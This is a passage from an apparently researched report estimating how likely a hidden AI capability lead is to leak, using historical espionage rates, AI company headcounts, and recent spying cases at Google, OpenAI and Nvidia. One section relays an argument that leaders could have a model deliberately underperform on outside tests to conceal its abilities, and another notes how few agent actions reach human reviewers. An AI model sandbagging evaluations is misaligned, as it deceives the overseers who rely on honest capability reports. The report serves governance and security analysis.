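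Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. Researchers had published results from Tuskegee in medical journals, whereas Snowden took great personal risks to reveal PRISM. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that none of the three whistleblowers had been part of the conspiracy he exposed. Bystanders who discover a secret at work can expose it too, so N should include everyone in a position to find out, even if nobody has told them.

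The rate p counts only disclosures that expose the secret, and most gossip does not. This answers Robbins's objection that a rate of a few in a million is absurd given how much people gossip. Security officers on the Manhattan Project investigated more than 1,500 leaks, yet the public did not learn about the bomb. Even if the project had employed its peak of about 125,000 people for three full years, those leaks would amount to 4 per 1,000 employees a year, about a thousand times Grimes's rate.

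### Rates from Los Alamos and Bletchley

The two great wartime secrets give a better idea of the range. The rates below were calculated for this report by dividing the number of known exposures by the number of person-years.

Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most and operated for roughly two years before Hiroshima. Rounding the staff up to 2,500 gives 5,000 person-years. With four known spies, the rate of espionage is about 8 in 10,000 per person-year, or 10 in 10,000 if the staff was 2,000. Because four is such a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 20 in 10,000. Using the Manhattan Project's entire payroll would lower the estimate to about 16 in a million per person-year, but most of those workers could not have told Moscow how to build a bomb.

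At Bletchley Park, a little over 10,000 people kept quiet about Ultra for the 29 years between the end of the war and Frederick Winterbotham's book in 1974. That is one full public disclosure in about 290,000 person-years, or about 3 per million person-years. This figure is less certain than the one for Los Alamos, because some of the 10,000 died during those years and many had never understood what they were working on. If only a tenth of them had known enough to expose the secret, the rate would be ten times higher. A strict count might also leave out Winterbotham, because he was an MI6 officer and the government had allowed his book. With no disclosures in 290,000 person-years, we could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 100,000 per person-year.

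The rate of espionage at Bletchley was more than ten times the rate at which the secret later reached the public, but much lower than the rate of espionage at Los Alamos. Bletchley's staff grew from 130 in 1939 to almost 9,000 in early 1945, for a wartime total of roughly 20,000 person-years. Counting one known spy, John Cairncross, the rate was about 5 per 100,000 person-years.

Espionage and public disclosure need separate rates because they have different causes. Soviet intelligence needed only a few willing scientists at Los Alamos and was looking for them, and the scientists who helped could hope to avoid detection. Nobody was recruiting Bletchley's veterans in the 1950s, and they had little reason to talk.

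The separate rates also give different chances of exposure to a rival and to the public. Let s be the rate of espionage for one rival and d the rate of public disclosure. The public learns the secret with probability 1 − exp(−dNt). The rival can learn it from either espionage or public disclosure, so its probability is 1 − exp(−(s + d)Nt). With s from Los Alamos and d from Bletchley, 1,000 people who share a secret for one year have a 55% chance of losing it to the rival and a 0.3% chance of losing it to the public. The two rates come from different secrets at different times, so the exact percentages mean little, but they show how a programme could still seem secure to everyone else after a rival has learned its secret.

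The table applies the basic formula to secrets that must last five years.

| Source of the rate | Rate per person-year | 100 people | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, public disclosure | 3 in a million | 0.2% | 2% | 8% |
| Grimes, PRISM | 4 in a million | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| Bletchley, espionage | 5 in 100,000 | 2% | 22% | 71% |
| Grimes, FBI laboratory | 2 in 10,000 | 12% | 71% | Over 99% |
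| Los Alamos, espionage | 8 in 10,000 | 33% | 98% | Over 99% |

For a group of 1,000, exposure ranges from very unlikely to almost certain, depending on the rate chosen. The argument from numbers is also weakest for small groups, as Ross points out about conspiracy theories. A hundred people would probably keep a secret for five years even at the Los Alamos rate.

### American spies since 1947

Larger studies of spies may not give a firmer rate. PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Department of Defense, has kept a database of American spies since the 1980s. The government founded the centre after discovering that John Walker, a Navy radioman with access to ciphers, had been spying for about 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) draws on the database to describe 209 people. Courts convicted most of them, but the total includes some who defected,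 died before trial or received immunity. It also includes a few leakers, including Snowden, and people who broke export laws.

Of the 209, 138 held a security clearance when they began. The rate depends on how many Americans had clearances, which changed a great deal over those 69 years. If the average was between one and five million, the rate was between 0.4 and 2 per million person-years, at least 400 times lower than at Los Alamos.

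The true rate must be higher, because the database cannot include spies whom nobody has caught. Herbig says there are undoubtedly more. Some known spies lasted a very long time, such as Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn, who spied for Cuba for 30 years. But undetected spies are unlikely to explain the whole difference from Los Alamos, since at least 400 would have had to escape detection for every one identified. A better explanation is that most people with a clearance know nothing a foreign service would take great trouble to get. The low rate is therefore a better guide to an ordinary classified programme, and the Los Alamos rate to one that a capable rival has singled out and where it can find sympathisers.

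An ordinary programme can lose its secrets even if no one tries to recruit its staff, because many spies volunteer. Of the 67 people in the database who began in 1990 or later, 60% did so. Money was the most common motive, but it applied to only 28% of them, and 68% received no payment. The authorities stopped about a quarter before they passed on any information, so not every known spy represents an exposure.

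### Where the formula breaks down

The basic formula gives everyone who knows the secret the same chance of exposing it, but a few people may account for most of the risk. Suppose ten senior researchers each have a 1% chance of exposing a secret in a year, and 990 other employees each have a chance of one in a million. Adding another 990 ordinary employees would nearly double the headcount but raise the total risk by only about 1%. Adding one more senior researcher would raise it by about 10%. An average rate from one programme is therefore a poor guide to another with a different mix of people.

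People also influence one another. Marta Velazquez met Ana Montes when both were studying in Washington, and recruited her for Cuban intelligence. Montes later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba and spied for about 17 years. In Herbig's data, 21 of the 62 people who began spying without a clearance relied on an accomplice who had access. Of the recruited spies since 1990, 40% were recruited by family or friends.

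The formula would treat Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers's decisions to spy as independent, though they made the decision together. When spies come in groups like this, more programmes escape penetration than the formula predicts, and a few are penetrated several times. The risk can also rise suddenly, for example if a scandal inside a programme makes many people willing to talk at once.

Compartmentation lowers N, but it also undermines Grimes's assumption that any leak is fatal. If a rival needs two parts of a method and each has an independent 50% chance of leaking, the rival has a 25% chance of getting both. The assumption also fails if nobody believes the leak. Germany received an accurate warning about its submarine ciphers and did little. Hagen gives a more disputed example from the assassination of Martin Luther King. Lloyd Jowers confessed to a small part in it and implicated government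 agencies, and a jury in a civil case agreed, but the government dismissed the matter and the press paid little attention. To allow for disbelief, one can multiply p by the chance that the right people take the disclosure seriously.

Nobody knows the exposure rate of a new programme in advance, so the overall chance of exposure has to be found by calculating the chance at each possible rate and then averaging the results. If a secret known to 1,000 people is equally likely to have the Los Alamos rate or Grimes's, its chance of exposure over five years is 98% at the first rate and 2% at the second, or 50% overall. Averaging the two rates first would give 87%, which is too high. If the secret survives the five years, it almost certainly had the lower rate, and its holder has good reason to expect it to last longer. But espionage can go unnoticed for decades, so a holder cannot draw that conclusion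 just from having heard of no exposure.

The rate can also change over time. A rival that learns a programme exists will look harder for people inside it, while a secret that has lost its importance may no longer seem worth protecting. AI could also change the rates for espionage. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) argues that AI will make technical collection cheap, flood the world with disinformation and perhaps weaken the security of electronic communications, all of which would make human sources more important. If rivals put more effort into recruitment as a result, the historical rates would be too low. But the same article notes that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which would make spies easier to catch.

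## How many people a hidden AI programme needs

A hidden AI programme might involve many thousands of people, but only those who could give the secret away add to the risk. They fall into three rings according to what they know. The inner ring, which includes the core researchers, executives and evaluators, knows how good the best model is. The middle ring knows part of the work, such as the training data, computer clusters or security arrangements. The outer ring, made up of builders, power companies and chip suppliers, sees the programme only from outside.

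### Counting the rings

Whether someone belongs to the inner or middle ring depends on the work they do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, to divide AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to pursue, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training and the tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. People who decide which experiments should get more computing power or who analyse the model's results have to know what it can do. People who clean datasets or replace faulty chips may not have to, at least until the company lets them use the model.

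A company's headcount sets a rough upper limit on the inner and middle rings together, but even headcounts are uncertain. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, gave the company around 3,000 employees in May 2026. A month later, the data firm Revelio Labs estimated 4,747 in *How many employees does Anthropic have?* Revelio's figure for 2023 is 617, about twice the 300 that Palazzolo gives for December of that year, so its method may count too many people. But its higher number for 2026 has some support from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, which a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the filing reports revenue of $33 billion over nine months and $6.6 million per employee over twelve, which implies at least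 5,000 employees.

OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 late that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $30B revenue with 5,000 staff* gives a figure of 4,500 for OpenAI in 2026 and reports a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, but it cites no source. Epoch AI warns that staff counts for OpenAI and Anthropic are reported only occasionally and may be months old when they appear.

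At least 90% of Anthropic's employees joined after 2023 by Palazzolo's figures, or at least 87% by Revelio Labs'. Such rapid hiring gives a rival many more chances to place someone inside. It does not by itself make a workforce indiscreet, since Bletchley grew even faster and the British public heard nothing.

The people with inside knowledge of a company's models are harder to count than its employees. Palazzolo's chart names 64 people with power at Anthropic, but it includes directors and members of an oversight body who may see only summaries, and it leaves out most of the researchers who work with the models every day. At least two dozen people told Axios about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. That figure is a minimum for the two companies combined, because it leaves out anyone who knew but didn't talk to Axios.

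Access can also spread far beyond the team that trained a model. Anthropic bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in December 2025. By the following May, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was using a pre-release version of a model called Claude Fable 5 for ordinary engineering, according to his *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Some members of the inner ring may not be employees. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own staff's, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

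A company could conceivably keep the group to about 30 people if it confines its best model to a few executives and lead researchers. Adding a full research team and its evaluators could bring the number to 300, and letting most of the company's engineers use the model could bring it to 3,000.

Such restrictions can discourage staff from using a company's best model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI required researchers to run its Astra model only in more secure computing environments, because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, Astra's share of the chips in one kind of training work fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their work to models without the new restrictions. Although OpenAI was not trying to hide Astra, staff at a company that restricted its best model for secrecy would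 probably also switch to weaker ones.

People in the middle ring learn about their colleagues' work by helping with it. When a researcher asks the infrastructure team why an experiment keeps crashing, the team learns something about the experiment. OpenAI reports that fewer of these conversations now take place because AI agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting. Posts in one of its main support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers. People in the middle ring may therefore know less about their colleagues' work than they did a year ago, even if none of them has lost a job.

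The outer ring is by far the largest, as it was in the Manhattan Project, where construction workers greatly outnumbered scientists. Its members can reveal that a site exists and roughly how big it is. The ring also includes the companies that supply computing power. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, including large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and others. A supplier can work out how much computing power its customer has bought, but not how well the customer's newest model does research.

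### A secret state programme and a known company

A government that secretly built an AI programme from nothing would have to hide the programme's existence as well as its models, so even people in the outer ring could expose it. An electrician who mentions that he is wiring an unmarked building full of AI chips has revealed the programme, even if he knows nothing about AI. Thousands of people could be in a position to do this before the first model is trained.

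The programme would also be expensive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a forecast that the price of the largest training run will pass a billion dollars by early 2027, and mentions Stargate, an American plan for 20 data centres costing $500 billion in total. A secret programme could start smaller, but it would then have trouble gaining a lead. It would have to recruit experienced researchers, most of whom already have jobs, as well as colleagues and friends who would wonder where they had gone.

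A state has ways of keeping people quiet that a company lacks. It can demand security clearances, send people to prison for talking and house its researchers in a guarded town. The United States did all of this during the Second World War, but Soviet intelligence still had four sources at Los Alamos.

A well-known company that hides only how good its internal model is has far less to conceal than one that hides a whole programme, and the people in its outer ring have almost nothing to reveal. The company can keep its staff, buildings and suppliers, and only needs to stop talking about one model.

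But the people who know about that model regularly meet investors, customers and journalists who would like to know about it, and many of these insiders have worked for competitors. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Palazzolo's chart shows OpenAI alumni in several departments. A remark to a former colleague could reach a rival even if nobody intended a leak.

The company may also reveal its progress to raise money. Anthropic told prospective investors that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company raising money on that basis has a strong reason to publicize its progress.

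For secrecy alone, the company seems to have the easier task, because it can hide a capability behind a publicly known programme. A government could seek the same advantage by taking over a company's programme. Davidson and colleagues note that a congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. A takeover would give the government people who already understood the work, but anyone who declined to join would understand it too, and it would be hard to explain why a famous laboratory had suddenly gone silent.

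### Whether AI can replace people in the know

AI could make a programme easier to hide by doing work that would otherwise require more people. The clearest sign that AI is already doing such work comes from figures Anthropic published in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. When Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates with people in more than 90% of the work. In August, about 30,000 agents (copies of an AI model that carry out tasks on their own) were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

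Few people seem to be watching these agents. Automated monitors analysed more than a billion of their decisions in August. A separate system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further automated review, and only about 50 cases a week reach a person. Agents do not add thousands of people to the inner ring, though they can expose their operators in ways that employees do not.

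Sumner's work on Bun shows how much one person can now do. He wanted to convert Bun's more than 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents some common memory errors. He estimated that a small team would need a full year to do this by hand. Starting on May 4, 2026, he ran about 50 automated workflows for 11 days. In each, one copy of Claude wrote code and at least two others looked for mistakes in it. At one stage 64 copies worked in parallel, and Claude's output peaked at about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner spent most of the time reading the output and correcting the process when it went wrong.

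The job was unusually well suited to AI. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks that did not depend on the programming language. Someone trying to invent a better way of training a model has no finished version to copy, and an experiment may take weeks to show whether the idea works. Even this one-man project attracted attention when one of its planning documents ended up on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Sumner was not trying to keep the project secret, but the same kind of publicity could expose a secret programme.

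The risk of a leak also falls by less than the amount of labour, because people still know a secret after they finish the work. If a small team means five engineers, Claude reduced about five person-years of work to 11 days of one person's time, a factor of more than a hundred. But had the port been secret for three years, it would have involved three person-years of risk with Sumner alone and 15 with the team, so the risk would have fallen only by a factor of five.

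The companies' own figures also show how much people still do. Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. OpenAI's agents succeed more often than at the start of the year, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

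These figures give a rough upper limit on how much AI could shrink a programme that would need 300 people without it. If AI completely took over 26% of the work, 222 people could do the rest. If each agent-workday at OpenAI were worth as much as a researcher's, 73 people with agents could do the work of 300. Both estimates of the saving are generous, because people still have to supervise the work that AI leads, and an agent can spend a day on something useless.

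The people who remain would also have the most to reveal. At OpenAI, agents do much more coding, technical help and monitoring of experiments than they did in January, but high-level planning is still a minimal part of their output. The people in the inner ring set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. So far AI has mostly taken over work that the middle ring used to do, which helps a company protect its methods but does little to protect the capability itself.

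The companies have not used AI to get by with fewer people, either. Anthropic's staff grew at least sevenfold between 2023 and 2026, while Claude went from helping with short pieces of code to writing most of the code. Much of that growth may have been in sales and other work not directly related to developing the models, and a company that cared more about secrecy might have hired fewer people. But competition pushes a company to do more work with the people it has and then to hire more.

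An outside review from earlier in the year gives another reason for caution about the companies' claims. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating its research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because later evidence suggested that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do research and development in key areas. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Newer models have since made that finding out of date, but METR's criticism of the evidence still matters because Anthropic also compiled the 26% figure itself, from Slack messages and other internal records.

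### The argument of Davidson and colleagues

The strongest case that a hidden programme could do without most of its people comes from a paper about seizing power. Davidson and colleagues begin by observing that even dictators depend on others. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse orders, and employees can report what they see. A leader who wants to do something illegal therefore has to persuade many people to help, or at least to stay quiet.

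Advanced AI could remove the need for many researchers. Once AI can do the research, a company could replace the people who now need access to its powerful models, and perhaps only its senior leaders would still have access to the best ones. Those leaders could direct the AI to build a better model without anyone else knowing. They could also hide the new model's ability by telling it to do badly on outside tests.

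The argument depends on AI that is better than top human experts in the relevant fields, which Davidson and colleagues say was far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. AI research has since come closer to their scenario, but no company has reported that its AI can do this research without human supervision. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Such a system would begin to do the work of the inner ring.

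Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a less extreme possibility among its several scenarios for AI development. As The Decoder summarises it, people still choose the direction, but a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the same scenario. A hundred people could then run a programme that today would need a large company. But the work that AI cannot do limits how fast the rest can go, and at Anthropic the people checking code had already become the bottleneck. To shrink the inner ring to a few leaders, a company would have to trust AI with the checking as well.

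Replacing staff with AI also creates former employees who know about the model. If 300 people know about it and the company replaces 270 of them with AI after a year, those 270 still know what the model could do when they left, and they have good evidence that it could do their jobs. Their knowledge will become outdated if the model improves quickly, but a rival may only need to hear that the lead exists. Crypto AG's owners had the same worry about the head of research whom the company fired.

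### Thirty, three hundred and three thousand people

The table shows the chance of exposure over three years for inner rings of three sizes. It uses two rates from the previous section, Grimes's estimate from public scandals and the rate of known Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

| People in the know | At 4 in a million per person-year (Grimes) | At 8 in 10,000 per person-year (Los Alamos) |
|---|---|---|
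| 30 | 0.04% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4% | 51% |
| 3,000 | 3.5% | Over 99% |

The rate matters as much as the headcount because the formula multiplies one by the other. The headcounts in the table differ by a factor of 100 and the rates by a factor of 200. A programme with 3,000 people at Grimes's rate is therefore less likely to be exposed than one with 30 people at the Los Alamos rate, and would need 6,000 people to match its risk.

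At the higher rate, the staff reductions AI allows look useful but limited. Cutting the inner ring from 300 people to 222 lowers the chance of exposure over three years from 51% to 41%, and cutting it to 73 lowers the chance to 16%. If the company starts with 300 people and replaces 270 of them with AI after a year, the chance depends on how long their knowledge stays valuable. It is 25% if the knowledge becomes worthless when they leave, and still 51% if it stays valuable for the full three years.

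AI could also reduce the risk by shortening the time the secret has to last. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years did before. If a lead became decisive that quickly, its holder would need to hide it for only a few months. At the Los Alamos rate, a secret known to 300 people has an 8% chance of exposure in four months, compared with 51% in three years. With 3,000 people, the chance in four months is still 55%. The 40% estimate is speculative, and the holder would also have to keep the secret during the years it took to reach full automation.

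The arithmetic assumes that the rate p stays the same as the headcount N falls, but p can rise. A company that cuts its inner ring to 30 has removed many people who might talk, but each of the 30 now knows more of the secret and has more to offer a spy. If some of them are well-known executives and researchers, a foreign intelligence service can find their names in a published organisation chart. The people left out may resent it, or start to wonder what their colleagues are working on. A smaller group can still be safer, because its members know one another and a security officer can watch them more closely.

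To keep its risk of exposure below 5% for three years, a programme could tell about 4,300 people at Grimes's rate, but only 21 at the Los Alamos rate. The larger limit would cover most of a leading AI company, while the smaller might not cover its senior researchers and executives. The smaller limit is probably more realistic if a capable foreign intelligence service is looking for sources. Davidson and colleagues think major adversaries will probably have at least some insiders in each other's top AI projects.

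## Espionage against AI companies

There is little public evidence that major powers have insiders in American AI companies. In the three recent cases that come closest, an engineer at Google copied confidential files while he pursued business in China, an engineer at OpenAI allegedly hid a recorder in a room where executives met, and the board of the chipmaker Nvidia is investigating reports that Chinese intelligence targeted its chief executive. None of these cases shows a rival discovering a hidden lead in AI capability, and no court has found that a foreign government was behind any of them.

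### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains large AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files he took described Google's own AI chips, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A competitor could use such files to build better data centres but would learn little from them about how capable Google's newest model was.

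Ding made his first upload on May 21, 2022 and his last on May 2, 2023. He copied the text of confidential documents into the Notes application on his computer, turned the notes into PDFs and sent them to a personal Google Cloud account, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Prosecutors first counted about 500 files and later more than 1,000.

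Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of the Chinese start-up Rongshu. The next year he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated for Zhisuan, which cited his experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

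Google took about a year and a half to notice Ding's uploads. In December 2023 an internal investigator asked him about some of them, and he said he had wanted a record of his work and did not plan to leave. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned on December 26. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. Surveillance footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. The FBI arrested him in March 2024.

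In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out part of the verdict on August 20. He found too little evidence that Ding had a benefit to the Chinese government in mind while he was taking the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government programme for attracting technical talent until late 2023.

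The trade-secret convictions stand. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, still above the standard range of zero to six months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" at sentencing, but his August ruling had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). If the August description is right, Google, one of the world's most technically capable companies, failed for 18 months to notice a clumsy thief. A trained spy who took less and never pitched to investors might have lasted much longer.

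### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked for OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, installed it. He had no authority to attend meetings in the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and the company's technical progress and capabilities.

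OpenAI used its own AI models to work out where the device had come from. Cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times that month. The company then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera recorded him checking behind the television, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Agents arrested him on October 9. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12.

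OpenAI found the device about two days after its installation, but the recording had apparently been going on for longer. Prosecutors said in a court filing that Alfozan had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report. They said they had found more than 160 hours of audio on his laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. He also allegedly photographed a confidential document on the terms of a deal with another company. Prosecutors said he had put some files on Dropbox, used AI to transcribe recordings, and renamed them by content, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi authorities*.

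Prosecutors have pointed to his Saudi connections. He repeatedly asked OpenAI's Codex tool for details of the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. He was in touch with the communications minister, who attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. A member of the royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bond, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

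These contacts are suspicious, but they also fit a man looking for his next job or business partner. His lawyers deny that he stole secrets for Saudi Arabia and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. In November, prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They later said they had found trade-secret material on his computer.

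Alfozan is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. On November 24, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Tse said the case as it stood was "no spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody because of his Saudi ties. His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

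This case is the closest of the three to the exposure of a covert AI lead. OpenAI had its unreleased mathematics model by September 2026, and a recorder in the right meeting could have captured how good the model was and what the company planned to do with it. No public evidence so far shows that Alfozan recorded such a conversation or passed any recording to anyone. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

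### The Nvidia inquiry

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train advanced AI. On November 8, 2026, its board announced an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Jensen Huang, the chief executive. A committee of independent directors is running the investigation with the help of outside lawyers. In a statement published by Nvidia, the board said it has no reason to believe that anyone compromised the company's secrets or national security.

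Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a former executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in two years. The Tech Portal's *Nvidia board opens investigation after reports that CEO Jensen Huang was targeted* (2026) explains that the New York Times and the Financial Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that American intelligence agencies had concluded she was passing information to Beijing. She was also said to have a close personal relationship with Jensen Huang, which would have given her access without a job at Nvidia.

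According to Mathur in *Why Nvidia's board is investigating CEO Jensen Huang*, her alleged task was to gather information about Nvidia and its head, and perhaps to influence the company to support selling its most advanced chips to China, which American export rules restrict. The alleged operation was therefore aimed at chip supply as much as at secrets.

Nvidia does not seem to have discovered the matter itself. National Herald's *From affair to espionage concerns* relays the Times's account that American agencies were already watching Alice Huang when they found her communicating with an American, later identified as Jensen Huang. A memo about her circulated among senior officials in the spring of 2026, about half a year before newspapers reported the case in October. The published accounts don't establish when the alleged operation began or how long it went unnoticed.

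No one has been publicly convicted in the case. Beijing called the allegations "groundless speculation", according to CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang amid allegations he was target*. Even if true, the allegations don't show that China learned of a hidden AI capability. A source close to Nvidia might learn which customers were buying unusual numbers of chips. That would suggest where to look for a covert programme, but not how well its models worked.

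### What a spy would need to take

A spy can reveal that a rival is ahead without stealing the weights needed to use its model. The spy needs only a fact that shows the lead and a way to make others believe it.

A spy might discover a covert lead from a test result. Companies and outside groups regularly publish models' scores on standard tests of mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning. If the best public model solves half the problems in a test and an internal one solves nearly all of them, a photograph of a single screen could reveal the gap. The spy would also need to know how the company ran the test, because a model can score much better with more computing time or extra tools.

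A meeting could reveal more than a model's test score. Executives deciding whether to hold back a release have to discuss what the model can do, how far behind they think competitors are and how long the lead may last. A listener would learn both the capability and the intention to hide it. A conference room may therefore be a better target than a researcher's computer. Most meetings won't cover these subjects, and someone has to go through the recordings to find the ones that do, but AI transcription now makes that much easier for one person.

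A research plan is less direct evidence but harder to dismiss. A plan that assigns thousands of chips to experiments only an AI could run, or cancels researcher hiring because a model can do the work, shows that the company trusts the model. A rival can also check the plan against later events, such as chip orders and staff departures.

These materials are tiny compared with model weights. A trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up two terabytes. Sending it over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours. A transcript of 160 hours of speech, at 150 words a minute, contains about 1.4 million words and takes up less than ten megabytes. It is roughly 200,000 times smaller than the weights and would upload in about a second over the same connection. A test score is short enough for a spy to memorize.

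Model weights are large files, which security teams can use to make them harder to steal. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that store its weights, so that copying a model would take a long time and be more likely to set off an alarm. These limits don't prevent an employee from leaking a number they remember or a photograph of a slide.

A rival service can test stolen weights by running them, but it has only the spy's word for a remembered score. Before changing its own AI programme, the service would want confirmation, perhaps from a second insider or a document, just as Moscow could check Fuchs's reports against Hall's. The recordings that Alfozan allegedly collected would have been more persuasive than an engineer's recollection of a meeting.

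### Security levels built for model weights

The most widely used scale for AI security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways to steal a model, including bribery and extortion of staff as well as hacking. They also define five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a company's defences could probably stop.

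| Level | Attackers the defences should probably stop | Resources of such an attack, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million |
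| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

Someone who steals files alone, as Ding did, belongs at the third level. An employee recruited by a major intelligence service belongs at the fourth or fifth, because the service can supply money, training and equipment, and combine the employee's access with hacking. RAND's advice includes keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and running programmes to detect disloyal insiders. RAND expected that reaching the highest level would take years and require help from governments.

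A company at SL4 might keep its weights safe from most foreign operations and still fail to hide a covert lead, because hundreds of employees could know exactly what the model can do. Some of the measures, such as searching rooms for recorders and watching for unusual requests, help protect both the weights and the secret. But the most effective protection for weights is to confine them to a few computers, and a company can't do that with knowledge its staff need for their work.

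*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) paid more attention to staff. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, which advises the American government on AI risks, drew on interviews with AI researchers and security specialists. They argued that leading laboratories were badly prepared for Chinese espionage and that personnel checks fell far short of what a national security project would require. They were especially concerned about employees with family in China, because the Chinese government could threaten those relatives. Many of their sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily judge how common the problems were. The Ding and Alfozan cases give some support to their general warning, but neither shows a government coercing an employee.

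### The dispute over vetting

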